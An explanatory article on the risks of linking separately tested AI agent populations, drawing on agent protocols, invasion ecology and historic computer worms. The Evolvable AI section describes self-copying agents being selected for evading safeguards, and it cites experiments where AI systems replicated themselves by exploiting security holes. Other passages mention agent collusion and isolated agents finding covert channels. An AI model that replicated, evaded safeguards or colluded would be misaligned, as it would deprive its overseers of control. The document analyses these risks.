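# What happens to agent populations when isolated AI ecosystems become connected

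## What it means for separate agent populations to become connected

Agent populations become connected when groups of AI agents that different organisations built and tested separately begin to affect one another. An *agent* here is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that repeatedly plans, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, and reads the results. An *agent population* is a set of agents that share an environment and can affect one another. An *agent ecosystem* is an agent population together with the tools, interfaces, shared records, rules and operators around it.

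In a hypothetical example, a retailer's purchasing agents watch stock levels, ask for quotes and place orders, while a supplier's sales agents answer enquiries, offer prices and book deliveries. Each firm has tested its agents only in-house, the retailer against simulated suppliers written by its own engineers and the supplier against simulated buyers, and both sets of agents did well. The firms then link the two systems. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes advertising companies that are building buyer and seller agents to deal with each other in much this way.

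A *channel* is any path, intended or not, by which one agent's output can reach another agent, such as a message or a comment in a shared spreadsheet. *Permeability* is how easily agents, messages, money or effects pass between an ecosystem and what lies outside it. The term comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to markets where agents trade with one another and covers influence in both directions.

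Permeability can differ between the two directions. If the retailer's agents can read the supplier's live price list while the supplier sees only finished orders, a pricing mistake by the supplier reaches the retailer in seconds, but a forecasting mistake by the retailer reaches the supplier days later as a strange order. One firm also can't set permeability alone. Tomašev and colleagues call it a collective property that results from many operators' choices, so setting it deliberately requires several of them to agree. Even if the retailer refused every link to the supplier, the supplier's agents could still affect it through a freight company that serves both.

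### Kinds of isolation

Two systems can be "separate" for quite different reasons, and the reason decides how the separation ends.

Sometimes infrastructure enforces isolation. For example, a retailer's agents may run on machines whose firewall allows traffic only to the retailer's own stock database, and they may have no credentials that an outside service would accept. If the firewall is configured correctly, it blocks any request an agent sends elsewhere.

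Accidental isolation, where contact isn't blocked but nobody has yet linked the systems, is probably more common. For years the main cause was cost, because engineers had to write custom code for every pairing of agents from different vendors. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this when they remark that practical difficulties in transacting may leave an agent economy partly sealed. The barrier disappears once linking becomes cheap, without anyone having to make a decision about safety.

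Isolation can also be merely assumed, when operators believe their agents cannot reach the outside but a channel exists. Suppose both firms' agents book lorries through the same freight company, whose booking form has a free-text field for notes to the driver, and every customer's agents can read those notes. The agents could then communicate through a field that neither firm has on its network diagram. In several incidents in 2026, agents that their operators had meant to isolate found one another. A leak in a test environment also undermines the evidence from its tests, because nobody can tell afterwards which results outsiders influenced.

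### Forms of connection, and what crosses

The obvious way for agent populations to connect is through direct messages. For example, a retailer's agent requests a quote, a supplier's agent replies, and either firm can log the exchange.

Shared tools and interfaces connect agents that never communicate directly. Each side sees only that a tool's results change. For example, if the retailer's agents book the freight company's last forty lorries for Friday, the supplier's agents find none available and reschedule their other deliveries, and the retailer's agents then react to the new dates.

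Information that agents write to a shared record, such as an order ledger or a queue of support tickets, persists and can be read later. An agent that the supplier switches on in March can read and act on a note that a purchasing agent left in January. Cutting the live link between the firms does not remove the note.

The strongest form of connection is a full merge, as when the retailer buys the supplier and moves all the agents onto one platform with shared memory, tools and rules. This leaves no boundary where anyone could filter traffic, but a single operator can now test the whole population together.

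Four kinds of things can pass along these routes. Agents can cross, as when the supplier gives the retailer a copy of its sales agent to run in the retailer's own system. Instructions can also cross, and the industry has begun to package them for sharing. *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Agent Skills, a standard format for bundles of instructions, worked examples and scripts that development teams can pass to one another. A retailer that installs a supplier's bundle on how to order puts the supplier's instructions into its own agents.

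Habits are harder to detect than written instructions, which a filter can search for, because a habit shows only over a series of actions. A sales agent may always open with a high price, or treat a long silence as a refusal, without any file that says so, and an agent that deals with it every day may come to act the same way.

Connection also lets one population add to the other's workload. One request to an agent often sets off several tool calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of preparing a user for a meeting, which can take separate calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store. If the retailer's agents check the price of 10,000 products every five minutes, the supplier's quote service receives 120,000 requests an hour, while the simulated buyers in its tests may have sent only a few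 hundred.

### The two protocols that make linking cheap

Connecting separate agent ecosystems has become much easier since late 2024, in large part because of two open standards.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) treated separation as a problem to fix, because models were "constrained by their isolation from data" and every new data source needed its own integration. Under MCP, the owner of a tool runs a server, a program that accepts requests in a fixed format, and any agent whose software includes an MCP client can use it. Connecting ten agent products to fifty tools then takes about sixty pieces of software, one for each product and each tool, instead of up to five hundred separate integrations.

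Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. In Rijo's account of an exchange, the supplier first publishes a machine-readable file called an Agent Card, by default at a standard web address. The card lists what the supplier's sales agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must prove who they are. The retailer's agent fetches the card, authenticates and sends a message. The sales agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task can pause while the sales agent waits for more information or credentials, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Results come back as files or structured data. The retailer's agent sees only these responses, not the sales agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

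That opacity protects trade secrets, but it also prevents each firm from inspecting the other's agents before dealing with them. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, would choose A2A again, but they report in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that it also did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origins for a second person to check it. A sales agent that receives an order for 5,000 units may therefore be able to identify the agent that sent it but not the employee, if any, who wanted the goods.

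The A2A project's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools, and A2A as the horizontal layer, which connects agents to each other. But according to Rijo, the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries. So the closest real equivalents of the retailer and the supplier would connect mostly through a protocol meant for tools, and anyone who looked only at A2A traffic would miss most of their contact.

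Adoption has been fast by every published measure. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026), by MCP's lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky, reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in the same month a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools had reached 98 times their January level by August. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April, up from more than 50 a year before. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into their cloud platforms. Some of the use is already close to the running example. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes shopping agents and merchant agents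 that use A2A for product discovery, pricing and order fulfilment. The foundation now hosts both protocols and, by its own count (2026), had 305 member organisations in October.

Download counts far exceed the number of agents because automated software builds download the same kit repeatedly. An organisation can also support a standard and barely use it, and Rijo counts only 5 of 22 AI firms that use A2A. None of the published figures measures how many agents from different organisations deal with one another, which would be the most useful number. The figures do show that the cost barrier behind accidental isolation has mostly gone.

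### Why a test of one population cannot settle the matter

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest treatment of what follows from such contact. It sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a shared goal. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete. The retailer and the supplier could run into all three, with collusion arising if several suppliers' agents learned to keep prices high together.

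Hammond and colleagues object that AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. An agent's behavior depends on its own design and also on the partners, tools and load it meets, and an in-house test samples only one kind of each. Part of the problem is the number of pairs left untested. Suppose one firm runs twenty purchasing agents and another runs twenty sales agents. Each firm has 190 possible pairs of its own agents, so thorough in-house testing could cover 380. Linking the firms creates 400 new pairs, each made up of a purchasing agent and a sales agent, so more than half the possible pairs in the joined population would be untested.

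This would not matter in a two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A strategy that is part of an equilibrium in such a game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so, as Hammond and colleagues point out, designers can build a strong player without considering its opponent. In trade, however, both firms lose if a sale that suits them falls through, and there are many workable ways of reaching a deal that do not work with each other. Suppose the pretend suppliers always dropped their price in the third round, so the purchasing agents learned to hold out until then, while the sales agents learned from their pretend buyers that two refusals mean no. Each population passes its own tests, but they close hardly any deals once connected.

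An experiment in the same report shows the effect in driving. The researchers gave further training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. One was trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which send drivers to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which send them to the left. Another model described road scenes to both. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The training that suited each model to its home roads caused the pair to fail. The experiment was small and deliberately built around this clash, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would.

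Agents can often avoid miscoordination by communicating. If they want the same thing, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But a supplier and a retailer want partly different things. When the supplier's sales agent declares that its second offer is final, the retailer's purchasing agent has to decide whether to believe it, and its training partners may have prepared it poorly for that decision. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent whose training counterparts were too alike can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

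Some faults also appear only in chains longer than any one operator would think to test. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each pass how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A firm that checks only its own step can therefore approve it and still contribute to an unacceptable result.

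As a remedy, Hammond and colleagues propose evaluating agents against diverse partners, including hostile ones. The retailer can do some of this alone by varying its pretend suppliers, but it cannot include the supplier's real agents without the supplier's help, and there are few places where two firms could run such a trial. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (June 2026) still described most safety evaluations as analyses of models in isolation. The company and its partners offered up to $10 million for research whose priorities include virtual marketplaces and simulated workflows that span several organisations. The results of a joint trial will also go out of date. Hammond and colleagues note that a model developer's update can connect or disconnect a vast number of agents at once without anyone intending it, so the agents trading in autumn may differ from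 those the two firms tested in spring.

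## What ecology knows about species and communities that meet

Few firms have run joint trials of their agents, but biologists know of thousands of cases in which populations that developed apart came into contact. Ships carried rats to islands, a canal joined two seas, and ecologists recorded which newcomers lasted. In an early comparison with AI, Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes dangerous AI agents as "selfish or an invasive species". The comparison is worth testing in detail, partly because ecologists have found that some of their best-known rules about invasions were wrong.

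### How a newcomer takes hold

Ecologists divide an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* describes a series of barriers that a species must cross to reach the last stage. A garden shrub, for example, crosses an ocean in a nursery's crate and grows in gardens until a bird drops a seed beyond the fence. To establish itself, the shrub must then survive and reproduce without a gardener until its population sustains itself. It spreads only if its seeds reach new places and cope with the conditions there. It can fail at any of these points, and some populations boom and then collapse.

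The scheme lists the barriers but does not explain what gets a species past them. For establishment, the key quantity is *invasion fitness*, the average growth rate per individual of a newcomer that is still rare among the residents. Rarity matters because a handful of newcomers barely changes its surroundings, so the residents set the conditions. In the standard Lotka–Volterra model of two competing species, invasion fitness equals

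r(1 − aR/K)

where r is the newcomer's growth rate in an empty habitat, K is the number of newcomers that the habitat could support on its own, R is the number of residents, and a measures how much one resident holds newcomers back, compared with one more newcomer. Suppose R and K are both 1,000. If a is 0.8, invasion fitness is 0.2r and the newcomers increase. If a is 1.2, it is −0.2r and they die out. The newcomer is the same in both cases and only the residents differ, so nobody can read invasion fitness off the newcomer alone. In this model, two species that can each increase when rare will coexist, and if only one of them can, it replaces the other.

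A species with positive invasion fitness can still die out by chance while it has only a few individuals. In the simplest model, each individual gives birth at a rate b and dies at a lower rate d, and one founder's line dies out with probability d/b. If the birth rate is 1% higher than the death rate, the founder has about a 1% chance of starting a lasting population.

### Why repeated introduction matters

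Most successful invaders had more than one chance. If each arrival independently has a probability p of founding a lasting population, all N arrivals fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.01, ten arrivals give about a 10% chance of establishment, 100 give about 63% and 500 give over 99%.

Ecologists call the number of individuals introduced *propagule pressure*, and the data mostly support its importance. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies and found a clear positive effect. In the 11 experiments with usable raw data, ten times as many founders raised the odds of establishment about elevenfold, which fits reasonably well with the formula's prediction of at least a tenfold rise. Most of the change came between 10 founders, which usually failed, and 100, which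 usually succeeded.

Moulton and Cropper (2019) dissented in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, based on 832 records of bird releases. But *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* found a strong effect of propagule pressure in the same data. It also noted that one of their analyses used only the 27% of records with releases of two to ten birds, a range in which success is low throughout. The re-analysis is more convincing. Small introductions can still succeed, though. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* recounts how five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 started an invasion of the whole continent in under three decades.

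The formula is weakest in its assumption that each individual's survival is independent of the others'. A hundred birds released in the same harsh winter may all die together, and populations of some species die out unless they start above a minimum size.

The formula applies to agents too, with the same weak point. The retailer's purchasing agents from the earlier example send the supplier 120,000 requests an hour. If each request had a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of causing a lasting change in the supplier's agents, the chance of at least one such change would be about 11% in the first hour and 94% within a day. But identical requests are hardly independent trials, since a model that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore an exact repeat. Requests that an agent rewords each time are closer to independent.

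### Enemies left behind and residents that resist

*A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* links 39 hypotheses to the success of newcomers, which suggests how unsettled the field is. Two of them, enemy release and biotic resistance, have obvious counterparts among agents.

*Enemy release* means that a species does better abroad because it left behind the herbivores, parasites and diseases that held it back at home. Torchin and Mitchell (2004) cite a survey of 473 European plants in the United States that had escaped over 90% of their native fungal and viral pathogens. Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues (2003) report in *Introduced species and their missing parasites* that introduced animal populations also carry fewer infections than native ones, partly because a small founding group may bring no parasites. In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) compared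 16 plant species in Europe, where they are native, and Australia, where they are not, and found that leaf damage was 6.55 times as high in Europe. One trained observer estimated the damage to all 11,600 leaves in the study.

An invader that suffers less damage than it did at home, however, may still suffer as much as the neighbours it competes with. Dickie, Allen and Waller (2025), in *When the novelty wears off*, find little evidence that invasive plants suffer less than the natives around them, and count more published evidence against the hypothesis than for it. But *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* reports a comparison of 47 pairs of plants in China in which the invaders did have less leaf damage. It also describes perhaps the cleanest test, in which seed-eating rodents cut the number of cheatgrass seedlings by nearly 60% in the grass's native western Asia but had no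 such effect in the American desert that it invaded.

The advantage may also wear off. Dickie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it lasted for as little as 50 years, because local insects and fungi start feeding on the newcomer or its old enemies arrive too. Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between the advantage and time since arrival, though 16 species is a small sample for detecting one. These enemies can then harm the natives more than they harm the invader. A fast-growing plant can feed a large population of insects and fungi and outgrow the damage, while the same enemies weaken its slower-growing neighbours. In a model by Dickie and colleagues, the native plant's population collapses soon after the invader arrives, even though the two plants do not compete.

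Enemy release could also apply to a harmful instruction. The filters in the firm where it first appeared may have adapted to catch it, while those in a newly connected firm have never been exposed to anything like it. In that case, the relevant comparison is between the new firm and its original firm, since filters are what limit the instruction.

*Biotic resistance* is the opposite pressure. Residents eat, infect or outcompete newcomers, so a rich community should be hard to enter. Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), in *A meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, found that resident plants and herbivores hold invaders back but seldom keep them out. In *Biotic resistance and vegetative propagule pressure co-regulate the invasion success*, researchers planted an invasive green seaweed in tanks with and without a native relative. Two months later, the invader had taken hold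 in every tank. It had fewer fronds where the native grew, but when the researchers had introduced it in large numbers, its runners were longer with the native than without it.

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, compared invasions across the Atlantic in both directions and found that North America's richer and less disturbed wildlife gave it no clear extra protection. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, rated enemy release as better supported across the literature than biotic resistance. An operator who expects a large and varied agent population to resist foreign habits unaided is therefore relying on biotic resistance, the less supported of the two hypotheses.

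### The tens rule and its failure

In the 1990s the British ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a rule of thumb, the *tens rule*, that many risk assessments adopted. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, the rule was that about a tenth of the organisms imported into Britain established themselves, and about a tenth of those became pests. There were exceptions from the start. Of the insects and other organisms released to control weeds, 61% established themselves, in part because people released them deliberately and in large numbers.

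Later data do not support the tens rule as a general rule. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) analysed 102 tests from 65 publications and found average success rates of about 25% per step for plants and invertebrates and about 50% for vertebrates. Out of 1,000 introduced species, the tens rule predicts that 10 will establish themselves and go on to spread. At the newer rates, about 60 would do so if they were plants or invertebrates, and about 250 if they were vertebrates.

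The share of established plants that become invasive also depends on place. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used records of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. According to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary by the American climate research centre NE CASC, the share averages 17–25% but ranges from 7.2% on some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

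These figures may be too high, because many failed introductions leave no record. Ecology offers no fixed failure rate that an operator could apply to agents. If anything, the weed-control releases suggest that deliberate transfers, such as a supplier's instruction bundle a retailer chooses to install, will succeed far more often than accidental ones.

### When whole communities meet

The examples so far involve a single newcomer species, whereas connecting two agent ecosystems brings together many agents, tools and habits at once. The closest natural event is a *biotic interchange*, in which a barrier falls and the plants and animals of two regions mix. In *When Biotas Meet* (1991), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared several interchanges and found that most were lopsided, with one side supplying most of the invaders. In a separate study, Vermeij counted 295 mollusc species that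 crossed the Arctic after the Bering Strait opened or descended from those that did. The Pacific supplied 261 of them, and the Arctic and Atlantic supplied 34. Vermeij favoured the explanation that regions that had earlier lost more species to extinction had more room for newcomers.

The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and biologists have been able to watch species move between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean. Galil and colleagues (2015), in *'Double trouble'*, put the number of non-native multicellular species in the Mediterranean at nearly 700, about half of which had come through the canal. Very few species have gone the other way. The water in the canal flows mostly northward, and the eastern Mediterranean is warm but drew most of its fauna from the cooler Atlantic, which left openings for tropical species. The barrier between the seas weakened gradually, as very salty lakes along the canal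 stopped many animals at first but became less salty over the decades. Along the northern coast, fish that entered through the canal before 1990 spread by about 44 kilometres a year on average, and later arrivals spread significantly faster, according to *Spatio‐temporal dynamics of exotic fish species in the Mediterranean Sea*.

Asymmetry can take much longer to appear. When the Isthmus of Panama joined the Americas about three million years ago, land mammals crossed in both directions in what palaeontologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. Marshall, Webb and colleagues found that 24 northern genera initially moved south and 12 southern genera moved north (*Mammalian Evolution and the Great American Interchange*, 1982). These numbers were roughly proportional to the number of genera on each continent, so the early exchange looked even. The northern immigrants then produced many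 new genera in the south. Today about half of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while about a tenth of North America's descend from southern ones. Carrillo and colleagues trace much of the imbalance to heavier extinction among southern mammals, which left fewer of them to move north (*Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*, 2020). A week-long test of two firms' agents could similarly end before a major imbalance appears.

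A species' origins can also give it an advantage. *The Evolutionary Edge That Makes Some Plants Invincible* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) describes an experiment that introduced 166 plant species into grasslands in Central Europe. Species from regions with a more varied evolutionary history established themselves more often, especially in the first year. By analogy, agents that trained with many kinds of partners might displace agents that trained with only a few, though nobody has shown this for agents from separate firms.

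Microbes usually arrive as communities. A leaf that lands on soil brings its bacteria with it, and a river carries its own into the sea. *Interchange of entire communities* (Rillig et al., 2015) named such meetings *community coalescence*. Many bacteria live on one another's waste products, so species that depend on each other may survive or die out together. *A single community dominates structure and function of a mixture of multiple methanogenic communities* (Sierocinski et al., 2017) found that a mixture of several methane-producing communities came to resemble whichever had produced the most methane alone. *Top-down and bottom-up cohesiveness in microbial community coalescence* (Diaz-Colunga et al., 2022) reports more than 100 invasion and coalescence experiments. The most abundant species often helped other members of its community survive, and sometimes those members determined whether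 it survived.

The supplier's sales agents, quoting tool and pricing rules may fit together in the same way. A sales agent that performs badly on its own in the retailer's system might take over if the quoting tool and pricing rules come with it. If so, a test that imports agents one at a time would understate the effects of a full merge.

### Where agents differ from species

The most obvious difference between animals and agents is how fast they can multiply. The muskrats spread across Europe by breeding, but an operator with enough budget can start 10,000 copies of an agent in minutes. The critical range of 10 to 100 founders then matters little, and the agent's spread is limited instead by how many systems give it access.

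Owners can also rewrite agents. A native plant that faces a new insect may need many generations to evolve a defence, while a retailer can change its purchasing agents the same afternoon. Resistance among agents could therefore be much stronger than anything ecologists have measured, if somebody notices the problem. But a bad edit reaches every copy at once, leaving no unaffected residents from which the population could recover.

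An owner can also switch an agent off, which has no real equivalent in ecology. Smallpox, by contrast, is the only human disease that people have eradicated. Owners can do this only within their own systems, though. The retailer can revoke the credentials of a supplier's agent but cannot delete copies that run elsewhere or notes that the agent left in a shared ledger.

Agents differ from animals most deeply in how they inherit traits. Animals get their genes from their parents, but a purchasing agent can pick up the habit of opening with an extreme price from a sales agent that shares none of its code. Bacteria come closest to this, because they can pass small loops of DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance, to unrelated cells. So when agent populations meet, the invader may be a habit or an instruction that spreads through a fixed set of agents. Counting foreign agents would then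 miss it, and removing the agent that brought it would not remove it. Invasion fitness still makes sense, as the rate at which agents take up a rare habit minus the rate at which they drop it.

Agents also don't share the history that made organisms compete. *Instrumental succession* criticises much speculation about AI for assuming that advanced systems will act like living things, even though natural selection shaped living things to reproduce and people engineer AI for other purposes. Whether selection could come to shape AI in the same way has been disputed since at least 2023, when Hendrycks argued that it would.

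### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels warn that there may soon be AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in the simulation, followed by parasites of those parasites.

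The biologists worry most about imperfect control. If a safeguard removes 99 of every 100 self-copying agents, the survivor is likely to be one that can evade it, and its copies inherit that ability. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the biologists' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may weaken that control. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. The proposed remedy is centralised human control over AI reproduction, with no gaps.

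In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that blind evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. Boudry sees AI as a domesticated species. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, human-made coding tests largely determine which agents leave offspring. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. If agents did escape and reproduce unsupervised, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses, and supports a ban on releasing such agents.

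Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so rare catastrophic faults will slip through. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or by exploiting security holes, but concede that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders bred dogs successfully for millennia without understanding genes, and objects to their appeal to precaution, which can ignore the benefits lost through a restriction.

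The disagreement most relevant to connected populations is over who does the selecting. In the PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues point to models anyone can download and agent templates anyone can modify, and argue that with so many people copying and choosing, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry counters that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops, often without meaning to, and their differing tastes made it less likely that one selfish type would dominate everywhere.

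Connection makes that distinction harder to apply. Suppose sales agents that stall close more deals, and fifty suppliers each run software that automatically copies the settings of whichever agents sell most. The process is breeding in Boudry's sense because people chose the target, although nobody chose stalling. A supplier that noticed could correct its own agents, but it would lose sales to the other forty-nine, and shared templates would keep bringing in agents that stall. Neither side cites a case in which deployed agents evolved this way, so the example shows only that having people set the goal does not settle whether anyone is in control.

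Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more practical approach. They would assess whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist from one version to the next, how those vary, what selects among them, and what the system can reach outside itself. For high-impact systems, they would also require developers to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and model changes. If the fifty suppliers kept such records, an investigator could trace when stalling first appeared and which templates carried it.

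## How computer worms crossed from one network to another

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. They have crossed between separate networks within days or minutes and left logs of their traffic, whereas biologists usually have to reconstruct an invasion years later from patchy records. Worms also travelled over links that people had built, often for good reasons, which makes them a closer precedent for connected agents than any invasive plant or animal.

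### The Christmas Tree EXEC

In December 1987 a student in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, West Germany, wrote a program to send Christmas greetings to friends. As Virus Bulletin (1990) recounts, it arrived by email with an invitation to run it. When run, the program displayed a Christmas tree drawn in asterisks while it read the user's address files and mailed a copy of itself to everybody in them.

The first known infection was on 9 December on EARN, a European academic network. EARN was linked to BITNET, an American network, and BITNET was linked to VNET, which IBM used to communicate with customers and suppliers. Both links were deliberate, and the program crossed them as ordinary mail, usually from someone the recipient knew. It could run on both university and IBM machines because they used the same mainframe operating system. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), who worked at IBM's research centre,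 write of "the surprising effect it had once it got inside IBM".

The accounts disagree about when that happened. Virus Bulletin dates the program's arrival on VNET to 15 December and the network's paralysis to the 17th. But CompuServe Magazine's *Virus History Timeline* (1990) reprints an item dated 12 December about a jam the day before, which tied up computers at IBM plants across the United States for up to 90 minutes. The earlier date is more credible, since nobody could have reported the jam before it happened. If that date is right, the program took about two days to get from a German university into IBM. The company had to turn off links between terminals for a while to deal with it.

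### The Morris worm

The Morris worm could spread between computers without anyone having to run it. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that it broke into machines through flaws in utility programs that came with Berkeley's version of UNIX. The worm infected only two types of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, but universities, companies and government laboratories across the early Internet used them.

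Morris meant the worm to run once on each machine, but a bug let copies pile up until the machines stopped working. Virus Bulletin reports that about 6,200 machines crashed. *Code Red, Code Red II, and SirCam Attacks Highlight Need for Proactive Measures* (Rhodes, 2001), congressional testimony for the US General Accounting Office, puts the figure at about 10% of American computers on the Internet. The network had some 88,000 computers at the time, so 6,200 would be about 7%, and both figures are best read as estimates.

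Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, date the release to 18:00 and a public warning from a Harvard researcher to 00:34. In under twelve hours, programmers at Berkeley worked out interim steps to halt the worm, according to Spafford. Many sites disconnected without waiting for them. The US military also closed the mail bridges between its own network, Milnet, and the Arpanet, which researchers used. Disconnecting protected machines the worm had not yet reached. But the Internet was also a primary means of communication among security experts, as Rhodes points out, so sites that disconnected had more difficulty getting the repair instructions.

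### Code Red and the growth equation

Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. A security firm published the flaw on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft released a patch eight days later, but hundreds of thousands of machines remained unpatched. The first version appeared in mid-July and spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try to infect the same addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under fourteen hours.

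Moore and colleagues measured the Code Red outbreak from outside by recording what infected machines sent to unused addresses. They found 390 senders with addresses reserved for private networks. The worm had probably entered those networks through computers that were also connected to the internet, and it may have infected many more internal machines that outsiders could not see. Its successor, Code Red II, aimed seven of every eight infection attempts at addresses near that of the infected machine, so one entry through a firewall could expose a whole internal network.

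Some organisations protected themselves by disconnecting. The US Treasury's Financial Management Service disconnected from the Internet after an infection, and the Defense Department briefly shut down its public websites. But the outbreak ended mainly because the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC. It survived on machines whose clocks were wrong, and when its code allowed it to spread again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 machines by midnight.

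Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple equation to this growth. Let a be the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still clean. Once a fraction a is infected, the same fraction of each machine's finds is wasted, so each infects only K(1 − a) new machines an hour. Multiplying by the fraction already infected gives

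da/dt = K a (1 − a)

While a is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K. Later, most machines the worm finds are already infected, so growth levels off. For 19 July, the best fit was a K of 1.8 per hour, so the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 23 minutes.

K combines how fast a worm searches with how common its targets are. For a worm that picks addresses at random,

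K = sN/A

where s is the number of addresses that one copy tries per hour, N is the number of vulnerable machines and A is the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion on the Internet of the time. Patching a machine therefore protects it and also slows the worm for everyone else.

When Code Red returned on 1 August, K had fallen to 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the eleven days before it returned. But Moore and colleagues tested random samples of the infected machines and found that only 32% had been patched by then, despite heavy news coverage. The share rose to 64% after the worm came back. Some of the difference could be due to owners switching machines off or putting them behind filters, which lowers K without patching.

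The equation leaves out recovery and barriers such as firewalls, both of which matter for connected populations. Infected machines stay infected, so with any K above zero, every vulnerable machine eventually becomes infected. Every machine in the equation can also reach every other equally easily. In a model with recovery and two partly separate networks, whether an infection takes off depends on a threshold set by both networks together.

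### Slammer and the limits of human response

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a patch the previous July. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes its speed largely to its size. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet. Unlike Code Red, it didn't have to wait for replies from its targets, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

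In the first minute, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become about 130 after one minute and 18,000 after two. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, which would take about 16 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds. This doubling time corresponds to a K of about 4.9 per minute, and the growth equation then gives 90% infection at about 2.7 minutes. Slammer took longer, though still under ten minutes, because its own traffic clogged the links it was spreading over.

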